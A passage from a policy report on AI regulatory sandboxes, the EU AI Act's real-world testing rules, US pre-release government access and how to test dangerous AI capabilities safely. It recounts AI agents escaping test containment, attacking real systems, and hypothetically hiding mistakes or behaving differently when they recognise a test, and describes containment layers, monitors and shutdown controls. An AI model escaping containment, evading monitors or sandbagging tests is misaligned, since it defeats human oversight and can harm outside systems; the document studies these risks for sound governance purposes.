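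Job applicants must give informed consent before they take part. The start-up has to explain the purpose and length of the test, the applicants' rights, and how to ask for the tool's output to be reversed or disregarded. Consent must also be freely given. That is as doubtful here as it was for the reuse of old applications, so the employer should offer an ordinary review to anyone who refuses. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. The test must then not harm the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

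Anyone can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted immediately. If an applicant withdraws, recruiters should read their application without the ranking.

People must also be able to reverse or ignore the system's output. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant, but only until somebody else gets the job, so the employer should keep the vacancy open until a recruiter has read every application. Reversing an output does not always reverse its effects, because a doctor can cancel a wrong prescription for a blood thinner but cannot undo the resulting stroke.

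If a serious incident occurs, the provider must act immediately to reduce the harm. If it cannot, it must end the test or suspend it until the harm can be reduced. The provider must also have a procedure for recalling the system quickly. It normally has up to 15 days to report the incident to the authority, but less time for deaths and the most widespread harm. Utah's 24-hour limit is better suited to software, which can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in two weeks.

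Article 60 does not require stages. A provider could meet all of its conditions and still give the system its full role on the first day, or finish after 20 cases and learn very little. The authority can ask for stages when it reviews the plan, and it usually should for a tool that ranks or diagnoses people.

### What Article 60a adds

Article 60 originally covered only uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The July 2026 amendment widened the scope of real-world testing, with effect from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The Commission had proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A European version of Nolla's app would probably still have to follow the separate rules on clinical investigations.

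Article 60a covers products that have their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. Under the Commission's proposal, interested member states would first sign a voluntary agreement with the Commission that sets the requirements for the test. Such an agreement makes sense for a self-driving car because the people most at risk may be pedestrians who never agreed to take part. They cannot withdraw from the test, and nobody can reverse a collision, so the agreement would have to protect them by other means, such as a safety driver, a speed limit and a restricted route.

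## Whether a sandbox can admit potentially malicious AI

Self-driving cars, prescription apps and recruitment software can hurt people, but their developers try to prevent it. With potentially malicious AI, an authority has to assess how much harm the system could do if someone deliberately misused it, or if the system itself pursued a harmful goal. Regulatory sandboxes suit some of these systems much better than others, depending on who built them and who controls them.

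### What a test would ask

Suppose police seize a program that a gang built to write fraudulent emails. Investigators want to know whom it targets, what traces it leaves and how banks could block its messages, but they do not want to help it reach the market. The gang will not apply to a sandbox, because that would mean confessing to a crime, so there is no provider to sign a sandbox plan, correct faults or compensate victims.

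With a general model, such as the one behind a popular chatbot, testers need to measure how much the model adds to the search engines and hacking tools that attackers already have. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 untrained volunteers, in three groups of 100, try to break into a practice network. Five succeed with ordinary tools, 30 with the model when its safeguards are off, and eight with the model when they are on. Without safeguards, the model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 22 of those points. The remaining three could easily be chance, so the safeguards seem to work while they are in place. But anyone who steals the model's files may be able to remove the safeguards, so the developer must base its protection of those files on the 25-point increase.

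Developers cannot rely on predicting such figures, so each new version needs a new test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in the most advanced models.

An AI agent might also act against the people who run it, for example by hiding a mistake or copying itself to another computer before they can switch it off. Testers would check whether it behaves the same way when it appears to be unobserved, whether it obeys an order to stop, and whether a monitor detects it if it doesn't. Such an agent could also interfere with the test itself, and a log that shows no problems is weak evidence if the agent could have edited it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) therefore covers attacks on the test equipment and its records as well as harm to the outside world.

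### Proposals that come close

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a regulatory sandbox that would admit AI built for harm. The closest idea is in Lance Eliot's March 2026 Forbes column, *AI Sandboxes Are Crucial Regulatory Safety Nets For Advancing AI*. Eliot describes laws that would let companies work on AI that might go badly wrong only inside a tightly controlled environment. Such a law might make the sandbox compulsory for high-risk projects, let medium-risk ones apply and exclude low-risk ones. Either the government or the developer could build the environment. Eliot notes that critics distrust developer-built environments, and that a compulsory sandbox might cost more than small developers can afford.

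Eliot is thinking of companies that might cause harm by accident, not of criminals. His one example of a law sets up a voluntary sandbox in Texas, and the provision he quotes offers participants "limited access to the market", which is nearly the opposite of containment. Truby and his co-authors propose delaying liability, which would also encourage risky products, but those products have a legitimate purpose.

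Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a technical sandbox for regulators. When a user asks an AI agent to collect product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague, KNOX first lists the laws that apply and which tools the agent should use, and in what order. A monitor then blocks any action that doesn't match the list. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the monitor should stop the agent from obeying it. Protected hardware signs a record of every action, so several regulators can check the record without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Producing this evidence slowed the system by less than 1%.

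KNOX is useful against an outsider who hijacks an agent, but Duddu and colleagues assume the models come from trusted public sources. A model trained to do harm might keep to the permitted steps and still falsify the summary.

Singh and colleagues compare the evidence that cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes provide. A cyber range can show how an attack unfolds, while a regulatory sandbox produces plans, approvals and reports but cannot validate the technology by itself. They propose a "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim that a system is safe to release can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If an agent fails to break out of a well-built test network but nobody checked that the monitors recorded everything, the claim remains weak. The rule is good for anyone who combines a cyber range with a regulatory sandbox, though Singh and colleagues do not propose that governments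 admit malicious AI.

### Why governments might want such tests

A sandbox could protect honest researchers from legal trouble. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write malware may breach the company's terms of use, and trying the malware on someone else's computer may be a crime. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to give independent AI safety researchers a legal safe harbor. It argues that tests before release are not enough when tens of millions of people already use these systems. A sandbox could offer narrower protection, limited to named researchers, specified tests and fixed dates. The legislature would have to authorise this, because a competent authority normally cannot bind prosecutors or waive a company's contractual rights.

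Written permission now matters more in the United States. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally.

Governments also have secret expertise. A company may not know whether its model's advice on a pathogen would help a weapons program, or whether a software flaw it has found matters to the armed forces. Officials with the right clearance can judge this without explaining their reasons to the company. But the company may then learn only that its model failed, which makes the fault hard to fix.

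Independent testers have less reason to hope for a good result than a company about to launch its product. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, accepts this in its Advanced AI Framework and writes that "self-assessment is not enough".

Early warning may be the best argument for admitting a potentially malicious model, because it can help even if nobody can block the model. If testers learn that a model can find flaws in widely used software, programmers can fix those flaws before attackers get the same tool. The American order creates a clearinghouse, run with voluntary help from industry, to find and confirm such flaws and decide which to fix first.

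### Accidents, leaks and reluctant developers

The tests themselves can cause harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the test environment and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI is one of the best-equipped developers in the world, so an authority that struggles to hire one engineer for credit-scoring software should not run such tests itself. It could leave them to a specialist institute and concentrate on what the results mean for the law.

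An exit report detailed enough for another regulator to repeat a test may also help a criminal get round the safeguards. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree. This reduces the danger but also lets a provider keep an embarrassing result private. The authority could instead publish the finding, such as "untrained users broke into the network six times as often", and show the full method only to other evaluators with suitable security, though the public would still have to trust those evaluators.

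Taxpayers may object to paying for harmful tools. The objection is fairly weak for a general model, because its developer has already built it. It is stronger when testers remove a model's safeguards or train it to deceive, because they create something more dangerous than what they received. Testers should do this only when they cannot answer their question with an existing system, and they should delete the modified model afterwards. It also matters which agency runs the sandbox. America's National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign governments as well as protecting American networks, so a developer might wonder whether the agency would report a newly found flaw or keep it for its own use.

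Many developers may not want to take part. A test can delay a launch, expose trade secrets and produce a record that others could use in court. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what American companies would gain by offering their models for testing. In the EU, an exit report that speeds up conformity assessment is of little use to a company that only wants to know whether its model could help a terrorist.

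An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objects more broadly to testing before release, because nobody can foresee every task a model will receive or every tool it will use, including tools that do not exist yet. It recommends a continuing system of safety management instead. The article is right that testing cannot prove a general model safe, but it can prove that a model is able to break into a network, which is useful for a government to know before release.

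### What European law allows

The EU's sandboxes are for innovative AI systems being developed for the market, so a gang's fraud program would not qualify. A chatbot could qualify if its provider wants to find out whether users can make it write malware and how to stop them. An AI agent that sometimes ignores instructions could also qualify, as long as its provider intends to fix the fault and sell the product. Duddu and colleagues write that regulations require companies to use a sandbox before release, but joining is voluntary under the AI Act.

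Joining a sandbox does not make a forbidden use legal. Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act can protect a participant from fines, but it does not lift the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation or affect criminal law. An authority could not approve a plan to test a manipulative chatbot on the public to measure how many people it harmed.

The authority's power to suspend a test over a significant risk is also hard to apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, which are meant to reveal such risks. The plan should therefore explain how containment keeps the risk away from the public and which findings would end the test immediately.

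Developers can do much of this work without a sandbox, because the Act exempts several kinds of research. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) sets out three separate rules:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.
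- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

The exemption therefore allows a developer to test an unreleased model on a closed cyber range without breaching the AI Act. It does not cover testing the model on a hospital's live network, even if the developer calls the product a "beta". Nor does a commercial chatbot become a research system because a university studies it. Other laws still apply, so a researcher who relies on the exemption can still be charged with computer misuse.

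The seized fraud program does not fit these exemptions well, because the gang built it to make money and was already using it. The investigators are likely to worry more about criminal procedure and the victims' personal data than about the AI Act. A police laboratory needs a clear legal mandate to run the program, and a sandbox for product developers does not provide one.

The AI Office's new sandbox is closer to frontier AI, but its legal basis covers only "AI systems". A company could bring in a chatbot built on its own model, and testing it would inevitably reveal something about the model. Read literally, though, the provision does not cover a model that the company has not yet turned into a product. This gap is significant because testers often want to examine the model without the filters that a finished chatbot adds. The Act gives the AI Office a separate power to evaluate general-purpose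 models when it investigates serious risks. That power suits a dangerous model better than a sandbox does, because it does not depend on the company volunteering.

### Government access before release in the United States

The American government chose a different route in June 2026, when an executive order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

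The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it creates. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the instruction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public until 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It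 got approval for a broad launch in July.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that this amounts to licensing. He says the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI noticed. He also objects that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. He writes that officials could, in theory, give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other without anyone finding out.

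The threat is less clear than Conner suggests. The think tank CEPA reports that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so Anthropic had not refused to let officials test the model. In CEPA's view, the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. But officials may also have learned of a new danger after the review. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

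A developer can no longer assume that it may release a powerful model without asking the government. For the leading American companies, the arrangement therefore works much like a licence, but it lacks the published criteria, reasons and right of appeal that make a licence fair. Even passing a review gives little security, as Anthropic discovered. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would be more honest than a voluntary scheme that the government could back with export controls.

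Several basic questions remained open in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers need access to American models.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. A criminal who cannot use a restricted American model can download one of these instead.

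### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its framework in the same month as the executive order. It would make tests compulsory for the largest developers.

| | US framework | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that volunteer | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks covered | Hacking | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen these |
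| Who tests | Government agencies | The developer, with an independent evaluator to examine its conclusions |
| What the public sees | The order requires no publication | Test summaries, a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator's review |

A "very large" model is one that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and have access to the developer's most capable models. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its criticisms. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", a form of regulatory arbitrage in which developers choose among private testers instead of national authorities. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. Evaluators with access to a model without its safeguards would also need security appropriate to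 that access, which partly addresses the objection about leaks.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan, which lets the government block or reverse a release, with a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block one. Anthropic's own text is more cautious, saying that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models. It lists several options and allows governments to begin with something lighter.

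Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests limits on this power, such as making the agency go to court first. These limits would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had in June.

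One of the suggested limits goes too far because it would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If intelligence officials knew that a model had solved a secret weapons problem, but the developer and the evaluator had both missed it, the agency could do nothing under these rules. Governments would lose much of the benefit of their secret expertise. A better rule would let the agency act on its own evidence for a short time and have a judge with security clearance review the decision.

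The proposal also sets no waiting period before developers release a much more capable model. They would publish a detailed report at release, so people could be using the model before the evaluator finishes its review. The American framework has faults, but it gives testers up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules, since the rules would bind its main rivals and the company already publishes similar reports. However, the proposal gives developers less relief than most sandboxes do. Complying would not protect them from lawsuits, and they would face penalties for misleading the agency.

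The thresholds spare small companies the cost, but they also miss small groups with bad intentions. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. That threshold would still miss the gang with the fraud program, which could adapt an open model on rented computers without telling anyone. Investigators would not be able to test the program until after it had been used to defraud people.

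## Testing dangerous capabilities safely

Investigators who seize a fraud program and officials who borrow an unreleased model from its developer both need to learn what the AI can do without letting it hurt anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published detailed results from this kind of testing and an account of a test that went wrong.

### Planning the test

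Testers should begin by writing down the harm they fear. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" hacking ability is specific enough to use. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. The second condition almost describes a test, but "well-protected" can mean many things, so testers also need to specify the protections.

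Developers should decide in advance what they will do if a model passes the threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends this and suggests that developers be ready to pause if the necessary safeguards are missing. A company that waits for the results can choose a threshold that lets it launch on schedule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

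The next step is to find a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. For hacking, this can be a cyber range. For biological weapons, testers can ask about ordinary laboratory work on a harmless organism, which takes some of the same skills. If the stand-in is too easy, it reveals little about whether the AI could carry out a hard attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic, with too little of the monitoring that defenders use, and then began building whole networks.

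Testers must also set the model's starting access, its tools and whether its safeguards are on. Tools can greatly change the result. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. A test report that names the model but not its tools can therefore mislead readers.

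Finally, the plan needs limits on time, money and network access, and a rule for stopping. For example, testers might end a single run when the model reaches its goal, but halt the whole series if it contacts any computer outside the range, until they know why it did. One named person should be able to stop the test without asking permission.

### Repeating the trials and sharing the results

An AI model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In AISI's earlier 32-step simulation, "The Last Ones", one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If testers had tried the older version only once, they would probably have seen it fail.

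Even ten attempts per version are too few to compare the two reliably. With nine successes in 20 attempts overall, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well have been better, and it also solved an industrial simulation that no earlier model had passed, but scores of 3 and 6 out of ten are weak evidence by themselves.

Testers should decide before the first run who will see the results. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maker needs the technical details first. The published results can leave those details out.

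Evaluators in different countries also need to describe their test conditions consistently. In July 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would let one institute interpret another's result without repeating a dangerous test.

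### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

The cyber range has no deliberately planted vulnerability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself. This is more realistic than planting a vulnerability for the model to find, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers cannot be sure that a way in exists.

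Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI gave it no other instructions and switched off its cyber safeguards. The table combines run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) with times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

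| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

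GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but by the same calculation as for Nolla's prescriptions, its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's as low as about 76%. We therefore can't tell from this test which model succeeds more often. GPT-6.2 Astra was typically almost three times as fast, however, and cost less than half as much.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct because all three OpenAI models were tested on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also show that Zero Energy was not trivially easy.

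### Absent defenders and a setup error

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team and no AI that responded to alerts. This is a serious gap because defenders would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours.

An outside evaluation suggests that these models may find it harder to stay hidden than to break in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result does not necessarily contradict this, since the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. It does show that a model's failure against one evaluator's targets does not mean that every other network is safe.

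The setup error in Zero Energy was a misconfigured router, which let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended, so they could skip an early stage of the attack. AISI could correct the error and repeat the runs. Until it does, the results show what the models can do from that closer starting position.

Zorz lists further limits. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly on simulated computers, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and used no cloud services. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but real companies also have careless users and forgotten old machines, which Zero Energy lacked. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could also have improved the models' results.

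The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also does not show that a customer could use the public version, with its safeguards on, to break into a company.

AISI could answer several of these questions in a follow-up by running the model with and without a security team, and with safeguards on and off. Running each of the four combinations twelve times (48 runs) would cost about $8,000 in computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The security team would cost far more, which may be one reason ranges often lack defenders.

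*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC says organisations must reassess their resilience now. It is sensible not to wait for a simulated test, because a company may need months to repair its defences and no simulation will match its network exactly.

### When AISI's own test got out

AISI has also had a containment failure. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

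AISI gave the agents internet access because an attacker would have it too, which made the test more realistic but less contained. The problem was also easy to miss. At a rate of 10 in 122, a test of only ten runs would have a 43% chance of showing no such behaviour, assuming the runs are independent.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing two months later, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

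### Containment in layers

A well-contained test has several barriers, so that one mistake does not let the system out. The outermost barrier is the network, which is safest with no internet connection. If an agent needs websites or software downloads, testers can put copies of them inside the closed network.

Permissions limit what the agent can do inside that network. The agent should have only the files, tools and accounts its task requires, and its passwords should not work anywhere else. Testers should also isolate runs from each other, or one agent might leave information for another.

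The model's weights need separate protection because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Evaluators rarely need direct access to them, since they can send instructions to a model on a separate machine and receive its answers. Any commands the model issues as an agent can run in an environment without access to the weights.

Staff can defeat all of these barriers by accident or on purpose. No single employee should be able to open the network and start a dangerous run. Someone must also be on duty throughout the run. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, so a team that works only office hours could not have supervised them.

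The last layer is a shutdown control that must work even if the agent, or the computer it runs on, has stopped responding properly. Testers should try it before they need it and measure how long it takes.

AI can help find holes in these barriers. AISI used advanced models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems and found some. The searches that involved more human work gave clearer results. These checks are worthwhile because configuration errors are easy to make. The router error in Zero Energy stayed inside the range, but a similar error at the range's outer edge could have exposed real networks.

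A second barrier helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. For example, if the same administrator account controls both barriers, a single stolen password could open both.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes this to its models having broken into some of Hugging Face's systems in July and to early tests that suggested the forthcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. Alex Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

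A second escape followed within five weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the shutdown mechanism failed as well as the containment. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

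OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new training environment. The headings of *Securing our frontier model training environment* list what the models found: ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI is better off learning this from its own test than from another incident. But a model trying to escape might not report the best route. OpenAI could check for this by planting a few known faults and counting how many the model reports. It should also repeat the test with each stronger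 model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new shutdown system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output. If it breaks down, the models stop too. This is the right default, because losing some computing time is better than leaving a dangerous model running.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. If monitors had needed two hours to detect the September incident, a faster stop would have prevented only what happened after those two hours. OpenAI has automated one such decision, so jobs stop without human intervention when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the safeguards.

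OpenAI also wants developers to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that this is still an aspiration, because new abilities make models hard to analyse with the same rigour.

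These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI both designs the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Government testing before release would not necessarily have caught the September problem either. Under the American framework, access begins up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, and this model was still in a training environment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now arise during development and have outpaced some of the practices meant to control them. AISI wants to help write technical standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

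### KNOX and the problem of trust

An authority that supervises a test usually has to trust the developer's account of it. KNOX, the technical sandbox that Duddu and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives the authority a way to check that account. It is designed to meet four requirements drawn from the EU AI Act: the agent must obey the rules, the model's weights must remain secret, the record must reveal tampering, and several authorities must be able to verify the record.

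KNOX is designed to protect against instructions that an outsider plants in something the agent reads, and against untrustworthy software on the computer that runs the agent. The agent and its monitor therefore run in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The authority has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which make the hardware. It must also assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine, which is hard to be sure of if the machine is in the developer's own building.

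The monitor compares each action with the plan. It also checks that the action uses only permitted computer functions and that no stop condition, such as a time limit, has been met. These checks are exact. The monitor also has to decide whether the action is lawful, which depends on context. For example, a hospital's agent may be allowed to send test results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company. KNOX uses a language model to make this judgment, and the model can be wrong.

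Each entry in the record has a digital fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. In simplified form:

c(i) = H(c(i − 1), i, m(i))

Here m(i) is the fingerprint of action i, and H is a function that turns any data into a short code. If someone deletes the 40th action from a record of 100, the codes no longer match from that point on. A forger could calculate consistent codes for an invented record, so the hardware also signs the final code to prove where it came from.

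The record also includes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which would be useful in ordinary regulatory sandboxes. The authority supervising the recruitment start-up could confirm that the firm was still testing the model in version 2.3, without seeing the weights or taking the firm's word for it.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 scenarios with simulated versions of 40 services, such as email and shopping. KNOX slowed the agents only slightly, but the simulated tools returned placeholder answers, so the experiment does not show how KNOX would perform with real services, which are less orderly. The hardware's signature also cannot by itself prove that the filters on computer functions were in place, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

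KNOX would not have suited Zero Energy because it blocks every action outside a fixed plan, and AISI wanted to see what the models would do when given only a goal. Evaluators could still use KNOX's tamper-evident record without the fixed plan.

For ordinary agents, Duddu and colleagues suggest that authorities could allow release only if the share of blocked actions stays below a limit. Authorities would need to use this measure with care, because one attempt to send patients' records to a stranger is worse than 50 harmless steps in the wrong order.

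### The weakest evidence sets the limit

Even a record that nobody can alter supports only some conclusions. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse robot on a test stand. Its sensors may record every contact perfectly, but if the calibration file is missing, nobody knows whether the forces were safe. Their weakest-link rule can be written as:

strength of claim ≤ lowest strength among the necessary pieces of evidence

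Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot is safe to release because its safeguards stop it from helping users break into company networks. An evaluator scores the evidence for this claim from 0 (none) to 4 (strong). The scores are illustrative.

| Necessary evidence | What the testers have | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Enough trials | 300 runs without a break-in | 4 |
| Right version | The exact model planned for release | 4 |
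| Realistic target | A varied network with a security team | 3 |
| Complete records | Logs of all runs, with a few short gaps | 3 |
| Determined misuse | Two testers tried to get round the safeguards for one day | 1 |

The average score is 3, but the claim can score no higher than 1 because its score for misuse is 1. Criminals will spend more than a day trying to defeat the safeguards, so another 300 runs of the same kind would not help. The developer should instead pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards for several weeks. If the testers fail and the misuse score rises to 3, the claim can also rise to 3.

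The developer could also make a narrower claim, such as "two testers failed to get round the safeguards in one day". The existing evidence supports that claim well, but the claim is a poor reason to release the model.

Under this rule, the Zero Energy test is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over that network, as AISI configured it, without human help. It is not evidence about the public version, because AISI never tested the model there with safeguards on. Neither OpenAI nor a critic could therefore cite the test to show whether the public version is safe or dangerous.

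The rule sets a maximum, and the true strength may be lower. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. The rule also depends on an honest list of the necessary evidence. A developer could improve its result by leaving "determined misuse" off the list, so the authority in a regulatory sandbox should settle the list in the sandbox plan before testing begins.

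### When a model recognises the test

Testers need to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test, but evidence of this is especially hard to get. A model may detect that a company's website has no customers or that a task resembles a well-known exercise. It might then behave more carefully than in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent hides its mistakes in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see the behaviour in only 2% of their runs. Running more of the same tests would make the 2% estimate more precise, but no closer to the 10% rate in ordinary tasks.

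If a model breaks into a well-built cyber range, that is good evidence of its ability, even if it recognised the test. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test might hold back. A model might also act more recklessly if it believes that nobody can get hurt, which is dangerous when the test environment is connected to the outside world.

Testers can compare runs that contain obvious signs of a test with runs that contain fewer. If the behaviour changes, the results depend on those signs. If it doesn't, the model may still have recognised both runs as tests. Testers can also monitor the model in everyday work and compare its behaviour there. OpenAI monitors the full record of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its written reasoning, although a model may not write down everything that influences it.

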